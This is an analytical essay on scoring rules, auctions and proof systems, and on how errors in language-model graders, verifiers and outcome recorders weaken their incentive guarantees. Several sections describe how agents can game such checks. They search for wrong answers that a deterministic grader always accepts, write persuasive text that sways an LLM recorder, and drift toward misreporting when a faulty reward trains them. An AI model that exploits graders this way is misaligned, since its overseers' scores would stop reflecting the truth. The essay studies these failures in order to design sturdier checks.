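# How imperfect model components break incentive guarantees in composed AI pipelines

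## What an incentive guarantee promises and what it assumes

An incentive guarantee is a theorem that, under a given set of rules for scoring, paying or checking someone, honesty earns the most or false claims fail. Statisticians have such theorems for forecasts, economists for auctions and computer scientists for proofs. Each theorem assumes that some component works without error, such as an auctioneer that finds the best allocation or a checker that applies its test correctly. Developers now often use a language model as that component. Language models make mistakes, so the theorem no longer applies as written.

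*Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) builds a scoring system for peer grading in a university course. For example, a student might review a classmate's proof by induction and write that the hypothesis is fine but the base case is wrong. The teacher reviews the same proof. A language model condenses the teacher's reviews of that assignment into a list of claims, such as "the base case is correct". For both the student's review and the teacher's, it then marks each claim 1 (the reviewer agrees), 0 (the reviewer disagrees) or not mentioned. A scoring rule uses only arithmetic to compare the two rows of marks. If the student didn't mention a claim, the rule fills in how often that claim holds across the class.

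Suppose the base case is correct in 75% of submissions and the rule awards $1-(r-\theta)^2$ per claim, where $r$ is the student's mark and $\theta$ the teacher's. (Wu and Hartline use a different rule from the same family for text; this one is easier to follow.) The teacher found the base case wrong, so $\theta=0$. A student who wrote that it was wrong has $r=0$ and earns 1. A student who didn't mention it is given the 75% rate, $r=0.75$, and earns 0.44. If the language model misreads a double negative and records $r=1$ for the first student, that student earns 0 for an honest, correct remark.

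The average score over all claims counts toward the student's grade. If the reviewer is a language model, the same average can serve as a reward in training. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses this kind of score to evaluate event forecasts and to train the model that makes them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to models that state how confident they are in an answer.

The *agent* is the student, or the model in the student's place, whose report is scored and who is assumed to want a higher score. The theorem assumes that an error-free reader does the marking. This reader is an *ideal component*, often called an oracle in papers, and the language model stands in for it.

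### Three guarantees

A scoring rule is *proper* if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than their true belief. Write $S(r,\theta)$ for the score of report $r$ when the outcome is $\theta$, and $q$ for the agent's belief. Then properness means

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[S(q,\theta)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[S(r,\theta)] \quad\text{for every } q \text{ and } r.$$

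The rule is *strictly* proper if the inequality is strict whenever $r\neq q$. Only a strictly proper rule gives anyone a reason to be honest. A rule that gives everyone the same score is still proper, though not strictly, because lying gains nothing under it (Lu, Wu et al., 2025, *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*).

The standard example is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to a 1950 paper by Brier. It charges a penalty of $(r-\theta)^2$, and the rule in the peer-grading example is 1 minus that penalty. An agent who gives an event probability $q$ and reports $r$ expects to pay

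$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2 \;=\; q(1-q)+(r-q)^2.$$

The first term is the expected penalty from the forecaster's own uncertainty, and it doesn't depend on the report. The second term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at $r=q$. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for claiming 90% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. A penalty of $|r-\theta|$ is not proper, because the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting honestly and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Trading profit is not proper either. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, points out that an agent can raise its profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, however poorly it predicts.

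Auctions involve several agents at once, so the guarantee takes another form. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns everyone's reports into an outcome and payments. It is *truthful*, or incentive compatible, if no participant gains by misreporting, whatever the others do. For a bidder $i$ with private value $v_i$, Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, write this as

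$$u_i(v_i,\mathbf{b}_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(b_i,\mathbf{b}_{-i}) \quad\text{for every bid } b_i \text{ and all rival bids } \mathbf{b}_{-i},$$

where $u_i$ is the value of what the bidder receives minus what she pays. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Take a bidder who values the item at 10 dollars. Bidding less cannot lower her price, which someone else's bid sets, and may lose her the item at a price she would gladly have paid. Bidding more changes the result only when a rival has bid above 10, and then she overpays. Properness holds on average over the agent's own uncertainty, whereas this inequality holds against any rivals at all, so the bidder does not need a theory of what they will do.

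Proof systems guard against false claims. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim $x$ belongs to the set $L$ of true ones. The definitions below follow Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*:

- *Completeness*: there is a prover $P$ such that, for every $x\in L$, $\Pr[\text{verifier accepts}]\ge 1-\varepsilon_c$.
- *Soundness*: for every prover $P$ and every $x\notin L$, $\Pr[\text{verifier accepts}]\le\varepsilon_s$.

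Completeness asks for one good prover. Soundness covers all of them, including those with a trick that nobody has thought of yet.

A classic example is the claim that two networks differ in more than their labels. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so the prover has to guess. A prover who falsely claims the networks differ survives 23 rounds with a probability of about one in eight million, the soundness level Shu and colleagues require in their benchmark of proof tasks.

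### What the theorems take for granted

Wu and Hartline prove that their peer-grading system is proper if the model that reads the reviews is perfect. They add that it is unclear whether the system is still proper if the model flips its answers on particular queries. The guarantee is less sensitive to errors in the list of claims. Lu and colleagues explain that the rule remains proper with a wrong list as long as the model reads the reviews correctly against it, although the rule then rewards honesty about the wrong things.

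Sometimes the component that a guarantee assumes to be ideal is easy to overlook. In *FutureSim* (2026), where agents forecast world events, the properness theorem needs an answer matcher that pairs outcomes one to one. A matcher that matches two differently worded answers to the same outcome breaks that condition. The reference used for scoring must also be independent. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) states that an agent's report must not influence the label that scores it. If a teacher's review is the reference and she reads the student's review before writing it, she violates this requirement even if no language model has made an error.

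The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism generalises the second-price idea to auctions of many items. It chooses the allocation with the highest total declared value, then sets payments so that each bidder's gain rises and falls with that total. A bidder can't gain by lying, because when she is honest the mechanism already maximises the total that her gain depends on. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, stress that this argument requires the mechanism to find the true optimum, which is computationally infeasible in complex auctions.

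A proof system needs a verifier that follows the protocol exactly and keeps its coin flips secret, since a prover who can see which network the verifier picked passes every round. *Trust but Verify* (2026) observes that a language model acting as the verifier can fail in both directions: it may reject a good argument for a spurious reason, which weakens completeness, or miss a flaw, which weakens soundness. Some soundness theorems also assume that a cheating prover has limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) distinguishes *statistical* soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power, from *computational* soundness, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time.

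Classical scoring rules also assume an agent that maximises expected score and holds one precise belief, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) makes explicit. Language models fit this assumption poorly. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and computed the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against those numbers, which is zero when the probabilities are coherent. In one particularly bad draw, a model gave 0.40 and 0.38 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.82 to the two combined. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for the most coherent model to 20% for the least, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's beliefs change while it deliberates, and Andrews and Sarkar caution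 that stated probabilities may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. In either case, the left-hand side of the properness inequality is undefined without a single stable belief $q$.

The agent must also be able to find its best response. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four language models bid in second-price auctions with values between 0 and 49 dollars. All four bid too low on average, from 0.5 dollars below value for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 5.3 dollars for Gemma 3 27B. An ascending auction with the same allocation and payment rule cut Gemma's shortfall to 0.3 dollars. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose older models so they would have mistakes to study. More capable models already bid close to their values, so the problem seems to be fading, but an agent that can find its best response can also notice when the guarantee no longer holds. In *Do Matching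 Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents almost always told the truth under a truthful matching rule, but misreported extensively under the Boston mechanism, a school-choice rule that rewards strategic rankings.

Finally, mechanism design takes the agent's goals as fixed, but training changes them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that a mechanism makes honesty the best strategy in the situation at hand, while a developer wants a model that stays honest after training, when its reports are no longer scored. So when a proper score is used as a training reward, the theorem establishes which report earns the most reward, but not how the trained model will behave.

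### Guarantees with some slack

A scoring rule is *ε-approximately proper* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[S(q,\theta)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[S(r,\theta)]-\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } q \text{ and } r,$$

so that no misreport raises the expected score by more than $\varepsilon$. For mechanisms the change is the same: subtract $\varepsilon$ from the right-hand side of the truthfulness inequality, as in *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (2021). Such a mechanism is approximately truthful within $\varepsilon$. Proof systems need no new definition, because $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are there from the start.

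A guarantee with slack $\varepsilon$ limits how much an agent can gain by lying, but it does not make honesty the best response. The value of $\varepsilon$ means little without the scale of the scores. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) notes that when utilities lie between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon=0$ is exact truthfulness and $\varepsilon=1$ rules out nothing. Even a slack of 0.04 can matter under the quadratic score, because it equals the entire expected penalty for a forecaster who believes 70% but claims 90%.

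These definitions are all worst-case, covering every belief, report and prover. A component that supports them therefore needs a *uniform* error bound, one that holds for every input an agent could submit. Good average accuracy is a much weaker property and easier to check. Milionis and Pires show that a tester may need a number of queries exponential in the number of bidders to confirm from outside that an auction is exactly truthful, because lying could be profitable at just one combination of bids. With roughly $n/\varepsilon$ queries for $n$ bidders, a tester can detect an auction that violates truthfulness on many inputs. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much of the rule would need correcting, not how much a bidder gains by lying, so an auction could pass the test even if it rewards a rare lie with a very large profit.

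### Three kinds of component error

Two numbers summarise the average errors of a component that accepts or rejects answers. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the *false negative rate* is the share of right answers it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine them into a discrimination index, known in statistics as Youden's index:

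$$J \;=\; \text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate} \;=\; 1-\text{false negative rate}-\text{false positive rate}.$$

A perfect checker has $J=1$. A checker with $J=0$ accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness, and one with negative $J$ accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The two rates resemble completeness and soundness errors, but they are averages over the pool of answers tested, whereas soundness error is a maximum over everything a prover could try.

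The same error rates can come from three different kinds of error. With *random noise*, the grader might return a different verdict if run again on the same report, and the chance of an error is the same for every report. *Fixed bias* shifts all scores in the same direction regardless of content, like a teacher who adds half a grade to everyone. The third kind *depends on what the agent submits*, so some texts are graded higher or lower than their content deserves.

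*Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) has small examples of the last two. Three open-weight models graded 40 correct and 20 incorrect answers, each written once in Standard English and once in the English of a second-language speaker. One of them, Mistral-7B, accepted 30% of the incorrect answers in each version. It accepted all the correct Standard English answers, so its $J$ on the Standard English answers was 0.7. Across the three graders, a correct answer passed in Standard English but failed in the second-language version in two cases, and the reverse never happened. Two cases are very few, and nobody in that pilot was trying to game the grader.

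In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate *manipulations*, which are changes meant to raise a text's score without adding relevant information, such as rephrasing it or appending the same empty sentences to every text. Language-model judges agreed with human ratings better than any other metric in the comparison, but they could still be manipulated.

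The same error rate can come from random errors or from errors that repeat on the same answers. The graders in the pilot ran at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from a model's output, so the same answer gets the same verdict every time. Mistral-7B's 30% false positive rate therefore came from a particular set of wrong answers that always pass. An agent who learned which answers these were and submitted only those would face a false positive rate of 100%.

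## How a component's error becomes a reason to misreport

### The 2ε bound

Write $U(r)$ for the score an agent expects from report $r$ when the ideal component does the scoring, and $\hat U(r)$ for the score she expects from the real one. Let $q$ be her honest report. Suppose the component has a uniform error of $\varepsilon$, so that $|\hat U(r)-U(r)|\le\varepsilon$ for every report she could submit. Then for any misreport $r$,

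$$\begin{aligned}
\hat U(r) &\le U(r)+\varepsilon && \text{(the component overrates } r \text{ by at most } \varepsilon\text{)}\\
&\le U(q)+\varepsilon && \text{(the ideal score is proper)}\\
&\le \hat U(q)+2\varepsilon && \text{(the component underrates } q \text{ by at most } \varepsilon\text{).}
\end{aligned}$$

So no misreport gains more than $2\varepsilon$, and a rule that is proper with the ideal component is proper to within $2\varepsilon$ with the real one. The same three lines work for a truthful mechanism if $U$ is a bidder's utility against fixed rival bids. However, an approximate optimiser can change who wins, so a small error in total value need not mean a small error in anyone's utility. The three lines also work for scores that estimate how much information two texts share, if the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ for every text. In a proof system, if the verifier's chance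 of accepting is within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal verifier's against every prover, soundness error rises from $\varepsilon_s$ to at most $\varepsilon_s+\varepsilon$. The increase is at most $\varepsilon$ rather than $2\varepsilon$ because the argument doesn't compare two reports.

The gain reaches $2\varepsilon$ only if the component underrates honesty and overrates the lie, both by the full amount. A fixed bias, such as half a grade added for everyone, gives nobody a reason to lie. Writing $e(r)=\hat U(r)-U(r)$ for the error on report $r$, the exact gain is

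$$\hat U(r)-\hat U(q) \;=\; \big[e(r)-e(q)\big]-\big[U(q)-U(r)\big].$$

A lie pays when the difference in errors exceeds what the lie would have cost under the ideal component.

Under the quadratic score, misreporting lowers the agent's expected score by $(r-q)^2$, which is tiny for small lies and still modest for fairly large ones. The agent's best report $r^*$ must therefore satisfy $(r^*-q)^2\le 2\varepsilon$, or $|r^*-q|\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is about 0.14. A forecaster who believes 70% might do best by reporting 84%, even though she gains at most 0.0004 by it. The largest possible gain, close to 0.02, comes from a report that is barely off. Because of the square root, keeping every best report within 0.01 of the agent's belief requires a uniform error of at most 0.00005.

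Coarse reports are safer. Suppose forecasters can only report multiples of 20%. A forecaster who believes exactly 60% loses 0.04 by reporting 80%, and a component with $\varepsilon=0.01$ can offset at most 0.02 of that loss, so honesty is still strictly best. A forecaster who believes 69% is less well protected. She should round to 60%, but reporting 80% loses only 0.004 more, so a small error can make 80% the better report for her.

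### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Suppose a language model reads the news and records which forecast events happened. It has a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.15, so its discrimination index $J$ is 0.80. A forecaster believes an event has a 90% chance. The chance that the model records it as having happened is

$$0.9\times0.85+0.1\times0.05=0.77.$$

The quadratic score now rewards predicting the record rather than the event, so she does best by reporting 77%. That report scores 0.8229 on average, compared with 0.8060 for an honest report of 90%, a gain of $(0.90-0.77)^2=0.0169$ per forecast.

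In general, with false positive rate $a$ and false negative rate $b$, the best report for belief $q$ is $r^*=a+Jq$. Here that pulls every report a fifth of the way towards 25%, the belief at which the two kinds of mistake balance. These errors weaken the guarantee without destroying it, since more confident forecasters still report higher numbers. Anyone who knows the rates can even recover the belief as $(r^*-a)/J$, if forecasters really do optimise. At $J=0$ the best report is $a$ whatever the forecaster believes. A negative $J$ reverses the incentive: with $a=b=0.6$, a forecaster who believes 90% should report 42%, and one who believes 10% should report 58%. ($J$ plays a similar role when a fallible verifier supplies the reward in training.)

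The $2\varepsilon$ bound is very loose in this example because it has to cover every pattern of errors of a given size. The 90% forecaster's expected score is off by up to 0.13, at reports of 0 and 1, so the bound allows a gain of up to 0.26 and a report up to 0.51 away from the truth. A designer who knows the actual pattern of errors can often get a much tighter bound.

Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapt a correction from machine learning with noisy labels. They replace the score $S(r,\theta)$ with a corrected score $\varphi(r,z)$ that uses the recorded outcome $z$, and choose $\varphi$ so that the recording errors average out. For each true outcome, the expected corrected score must equal the score that the report would have earned against the truth:

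$$\begin{aligned}
(1-b)\,\varphi(r,1)+b\,\varphi(r,0)&=S(r,1),\\
a\,\varphi(r,1)+(1-a)\,\varphi(r,0)&=S(r,0).
\end{aligned}$$

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, with solution

$$\varphi(r,1)=\frac{(1-a)\,S(r,1)-b\,S(r,0)}{J},\qquad
\varphi(r,0)=\frac{(1-b)\,S(r,0)-a\,S(r,1)}{J}.$$

In the example, an honest report of 90% now earns 1.14 if the model records the event and 0.14 if it doesn't. The average is 0.91, the same as with an ideal recorder. Reporting 77% instead lowers the average by 0.0169, to about 0.893, whereas before it raised the average by 0.0169.

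The correction makes the score noisier. Liu and colleagues' variance formula implies that it multiplies the variance by $1/J^2$, which is about 1.6 at $J=0.8$ and 100 at $J=0.1$. At $J=0$ the method fails, because the two equations then have the same left-hand side but different right-hand sides. The method still works when $J$ is negative, because a recorder that is wrong more often than right is informative to someone who knows how often it is wrong.

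The designer does need to know the error rates, though. If she thinks the false negative rate is 0.10 when it is really 0.15, the best report for a 90% belief is about 85%. If she thinks it is 0.25, the best report is 100%. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), an earlier version of the work, estimates the rates without any ground truth, using other people's reports as the noisy record. It measures how often one report is positive, how often two reports on the same question are both positive, and how often three are. Those three frequencies determine the error rates, provided the designer also knows which outcome is more common. Without knowing that, she can't distinguish an honest crowd from one that inverts every answer. The estimation error shrinks as questions and forecasters accumulate, but while it remains, the method guarantees honesty only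 approximately for a broad class of scores.

The method has some practical support. On 14 datasets of human forecasts, Liu and colleagues' scores reflected true accuracy better than scores from other methods that work without ground truth. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that forecast whether research findings would replicate and used surrogate scores for questions that would never resolve.

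The correction also assumes that, given the true outcome, the recording errors are independent of what the forecaster knows or writes. A language model that reads the forecaster's reasoning before it records the outcome can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a forecaster believes 60% but can argue for certainty persuasively enough to raise the chance of a positive record from 53% to 73%. Under the corrected score, she expects 0.76 for reporting honestly and 0.85 for falsely claiming certainty. Under the plain quadratic score, she would expect 0.746 for honesty and 0.73 for the false claim. The correction makes the manipulation worthwhile because dividing by $J$ magnifies her influence over the record.

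### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers measure error rates on a test set, but an agent chooses which report to submit. A grader that gives full marks to one worthless report in 1,000 and scores the rest correctly has an average error of 0.001 and a uniform (worst-case) error of 1.

The better a test covers the possible reports, the more tightly it bounds the worst-case error. If the average error is $\delta$ and the rarest report makes up a share $p$ of the test distribution, the uniform error can be as large as $\delta/p$. This bound may still be useful for a multiple-choice form, but it is worthless for free text, where $p$ is practically zero.

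Limiting how hard the agent searches can help. If she draws $n$ reports from the tested distribution and submits the one that scores best, no report becomes more than $n$ times as likely as before, so the expected error is at most $n\delta$. With $\delta=0.001$, this bound is 0.02 for the best of 20 reports, but it rises to 1 for the best of 1,000, which is too large to be useful.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves results of this kind for reinforcement learning, where a learned reward model stands in for the true goal. A low enough expected test error guarantees that the trained policy is close to the best one. But no fixed level of test error is low enough for every data distribution, mainly because training shifts the policy towards inputs that the test data rarely covered.

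### Errors that pass through several stages

AI pipelines usually chain several calls, like the listing and marking steps in the peer-grading system. If stage $i$ shifts the final score by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on every input, the total error is at most $\sum_i\varepsilon_i$, and no one can gain more than $2\sum_i\varepsilon_i$ by lying. With ten stages that each have an error of 0.01, lying can gain up to 0.2, and under the quadratic score the best report can be up to 0.45 from the truth. A later stage that magnifies differences also magnifies the errors that reach it, as dividing by $J$ did above.

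This sum assumes the errors all point the same way. Ten independent errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 have a combined standard deviation of about 0.03, while ten copies of the same error have 0.1. But errors change the incentives of an agent who maximises her expected score only if the average error differs between reports, and independence doesn't shrink that difference.

Yes-or-no records behave differently because they lose information at each step. Let the first stage record the outcome with index $J_1$ and the second stage copy that record with false positive rate $a_2$ and index $J_2$. If the second stage's errors depend only on the record it receives, then

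$$\Pr[z_2=1\mid\theta]=a_2+J_2\,\Pr[z_1=1\mid\theta].$$

Subtracting the case $\theta=0$ from the case $\theta=1$ gives a combined index of $J_1J_2$. Five stages like the recorder above therefore have $J=0.8^5\approx0.33$, and the forecaster who believes 90% should report 46%. The surrogate correction still works if the designer knows the combined rates, but it multiplies the variance by about nine.

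Developers can also use extra models as a check on each other. Whether that helps depends on the rule for combining their verdicts and on whether they make the same mistakes. Three copies of the recorder give the following rates:

| Rule | Errors | False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | – | 5% | 15% | 0.80 |
| Majority of three | independent | 0.7% | 6.1% | 0.93 |
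| All three must accept | independent | 0.01% | 38.6% | 0.61 |
| Majority or all three | identical | 5% | 15% | 0.80 |

If the three models make identical errors, the extra models add nothing. If their errors are independent, requiring all three to accept nearly eliminates false positives but also rejects more than a third of the correct answers.

Independent errors on a test set protect less than the table suggests when an agent can search for wrong answers that pass. Suppose each model always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers, and the three sets overlap only by chance. Then about one wrong answer in 8,000 passes all three models. An agent that can try tens of thousands of wrong answers will probably find one that passes, and can then reuse it every time. If the errors were instead drawn independently on every run, no wrong answer would pass reliably, and each attempt would have a one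 in 8,000 chance of passing.

### Designing for approximate truthfulness

Economists have long worked with this kind of slack, mostly in auctions, where it often comes from a designer's shortcut, such as rounding bidders' values to a grid or training a neural network to choose the allocation.

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, estimate the slack of a given mechanism from samples of bidders' values. They lay a grid over the possible values and take each pair of grid points as a true value and a report. For each pair, they average the bidder's gain from the lie over the samples, and the largest average is the estimate. The grid can miss a very profitable lie because a bidder's utility can jump when the bid passes the top rival's. They prove that a fine enough grid misses little if these jumps are spread out, and they show that this condition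 holds under mild assumptions for first-price, generalised second-price and several other auctions. The error of the estimate falls with the inverse square root of the number of samples.

The method estimates gains averaged over what the rivals might do. Balcan and colleagues point out that samples can't measure worst-case slack, which has to hold whatever the rivals do. The method also requires reports to be numbers that a grid can cover, and it is hard to see what grid would cover essays.

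A designer who knows that a mechanism is only approximately truthful can sometimes convert it into an exactly truthful one. *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (2018) gives a method for a single buyer, which it credits to Nisan. The designer cuts every price on the mechanism's menu by a fraction $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the mechanism then gives the buyer the option that is best for her according to her report. This makes truthful reporting optimal, but she might now get a much cheaper option than before, which would reduce revenue. Moving to an option that is cheaper by $d$ loses her $\sqrt\varepsilon\,d$ of the discount, and the original guarantee limits her gain from moving, at the old prices, to $\varepsilon$. She therefore never moves to an option more than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ cheaper. If the old revenue was $R$, the new revenue is at least $(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)(R-\sqrt\varepsilon)$.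 With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $R=0.5$, the guaranteed revenue is only 0.36, a large reduction compared with the 0.01 that the buyer could have gained by misreporting.

With several bidders, conversions usually target a weaker form of truthfulness, Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), in which honesty is best on average over the rivals' values. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) converts a mechanism to BIC without reducing the total value bidders receive. The method uses a graph with an arrow from each bidder type to any type whose outcome it would like at least as much as its own. It passes outcomes along each cycle of arrows, so that each type gets the outcome of the type it points to. When no cycles are left, it lowers payments until no type envies another.

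The revenue loss is at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of types, summed over bidders. Any conversion that preserves total value must sometimes lose that much, up to a constant factor. For example, suppose the types form a chain in which each type gains $\varepsilon$ by posing as the one below. Cutting the second type's price by $\varepsilon$ removes its incentive to misreport, but the third type would then gain $2\varepsilon$ by posing as the second. The third type therefore needs a cut of $2\varepsilon$, the fourth needs $3\varepsilon$, and so on up the chain. With $m$ equally likely types, the average loss is $(m-1)\varepsilon/2$. Earlier conversions lose on the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in revenue regardless of the number of types, but they can reduce total value. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (2019) shows that a conversion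 can run in polynomial time using only samples of the bidders' types.

I doubt these conversions can do much for a language-model grader.

These conversions require the designer to know what the mechanism does for every type and to adjust the payments accordingly. If she knew the grader's error on every possible text, she could correct it directly. A guarantee that holds only on average is also harder to convert. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with unequally likely types where the expected gain from lying is at most $\varepsilon$, but every conversion that preserves total value loses substantial revenue.

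Slack in truthfulness can also be useful to the designer. Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021), in *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, ask how much more a seller can earn from one buyer if truthfulness only has to hold within $\varepsilon$. With exact truthfulness, the best mechanism is a fixed take-it-or-leave-it price. If the revenue lost by charging $p$ instead of the best price $p^*$ grows like $|p-p^*|^\alpha$, the extra revenue is of order $\varepsilon^{\alpha/(2\alpha-1)}$, up to a logarithmic factor in the upper bound. In the ordinary smooth case, $\alpha=2$ and the gain is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ that is 0.01 before constants, ten times the slack. The seller must randomise to gain this much, because deterministic mechanisms gain only in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

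As with the quadratic score, a small slack in incentives permits a much larger change elsewhere. But Balseiro and colleagues assume that a buyer with several nearly optimal reports picks the one that suits the seller. An agent trained to maximise its score instead picks the highest-scoring report, so designers of AI pipelines shouldn't count on the same benefit.

Sometimes approximate truthfulness is the best achievable guarantee, even with perfect components. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. She can sometimes improve her score on the usual measure, expected calibration error, by lying. Suppose she faces a run of fair coin flips, each recorded as zero or one, then a run of certain zeros, then a run of certain ones. If she is honest, the share of ones among her 50% forecasts will usually be slightly above or below half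 by chance. She can bring her error to zero by continuing to say 50% on some of the certain outcomes until the share is exactly half.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when forecasts are made one at a time, any measure that gives calibrated forecasters low error and miscalibrated ones high error leaves some incentive to misreport. The simplest argument applies to measures that ignore the order of the forecasts. A forecaster predicts $n$ fair coin flips, followed by $n$ outcomes that are certain to be 1. With probability $2^{-n}$, every flip comes up 0, and a forecaster who honestly said 50% each time looks badly miscalibrated. If she keeps saying 50% for the certain outcomes, her record becomes perfectly calibrated, because half of all the outcomes are 1. The full proof also covers measures that depend on order.

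But the unavoidable gain from misreporting can be extremely small. Gokul and colleagues start from a suitable calibration measure, subtract an allowance for sampling error, set negative results to zero and add a small quadratic penalty. Over $T$ forecasts, an honest forecaster's expected error is then at most $1+\exp(-\Omega(T^{1-\varepsilon}))$ times that of the best strategy, for any fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Exact truthfulness is possible when the forecaster submits all the forecasts in one batch, because they can't react to earlier outcomes.

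### Whether small gains matter

Conitzer and colleagues argue that a small gain "does not preclude strategic behavior", since an agent may find a reliable deviation through repeated interaction. The defence of approximate guarantees that agents won't bother with small gains is plausible for a person who would have to study the scoring system to gain an extra 0.0169 per forecast.

Training repeats the interaction a very large number of times, and gradient-based training responds to any gain, however small. The forecaster who believes 90% and faces the faulty recorder could be a model that starts out honest. If each update moves its report by 0.01 times the slope of the expected score, the model reports 79% after 100 updates and 77% after 300. Noise in the updates slows this drift but doesn't reverse it. A penalty for moving away from the starting report helps more, but a quadratic penalty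 with the same weight as the score still leaves the model at 83.5%. The same penalty would also hold back honest improvement.

The defence is stronger for gains that are small because they are rare. Training reinforces only what the model tries. The calibration lie with $n=50$ becomes available about once in $10^{15}$ runs, so it would never come up in training, whereas the faulty recorder rewards the same lie on every forecast. A model that understood the scoring rule could still work out the rare lie without ever having been rewarded for it.

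## Auctions run with an approximate optimiser

Auction designers met this problem around 2000, when they wanted to let people bid on combinations of items. In large combinatorial auctions, the auctioneer can't compute the exact optimum that the VCG mechanism requires, and has to use a faster algorithm that sometimes misses it. Nisan and Ronen worked out how this affects bidders' incentives.

### When a lie corrects the optimiser

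VCG charges each bidder for the value that her presence costs the others. Let $a$ be the chosen allocation, $v_i$ bidder $i$'s true value, $b_j$ the bid of bidder $j$, and $W_{-i}$ the total that the others would get if she were absent. She pays $W_{-i}-\sum_{j\ne i}b_j(a)$, so her utility is

$$u_i \;=\; \Big[v_i(a)+\sum_{j\neq i} b_j(a)\Big]-W_{-i}.$$

The bracketed term is the total value of the allocation, using her true value, and her report can't change $W_{-i}$. With an approximate optimiser, she therefore gains from any report that leads it to an allocation with a higher total.

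Suppose bidder 1 values items A and B together at 10 and either one alone at nothing. Bidder 2 values A at 9, and bidder 3 values B at 9. The best allocation serves bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of 18. A greedy optimiser that serves the highest bid first gives both items to bidder 1, for a total of 10, and bidder 2 gets nothing. If bidder 2 bids 11 instead, she wins A, which blocks bidder 1 and leaves B for bidder 3. The other bidders would have received a total value of 10 without her and now receive 9, so she pays the difference of 1 and gains 8. Total value also rises by 8. Her false bid corrects the optimiser's mistake and gives her the same item at the same price as exact VCG would have.

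Bidder 1 also has a reason to lie. If everyone bids truthfully, she wins but pays 18 for items worth 10 to her, so she would do better to bid 8 and lose.

The formula for $u_i$ also shows that a bidder can gain at most the value that the optimiser missed by lying. VCG is therefore approximately truthful within $\varepsilon$, half the general bound, if the optimiser always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best total. But algorithms usually guarantee a percentage of the best total. If an algorithm reaches 99% of the optimum in an auction worth \$100 million, a single bidder could still gain up to \$1 million by lying.

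An auctioneer can't rely on bidders to repair the optimiser in this way. Bidder 2 gains from lying only if bidder 3 bids more than 1 for B, so she has to guess the other bids, which she wouldn't need to do in a truthful auction. One bidder's lie can also give others a reason to lie. Nisan and Ronen describe a single-item auction with a faulty algorithm that picks the second-highest bidder and charges the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at \$2 million, Bob at \$1.7 million and Carol at \$1 million. If all three bid truthfully, Bob wins and pays \$1 million. Alice then wants to bid less than Bob, Bob wants to bid less than that, and Carol, who values the item least, may end up winning.

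### Restoring truthfulness

The auctioneer can instead fix a smaller set of allocations before seeing any bids, then optimise exactly over that set. This is VCG with fewer possible outcomes, so it is truthful. In the example, she might consider only allocations that give A and B to the same bidder. Bidder 2 would then have to pay 10 to win a pair she values at 9.

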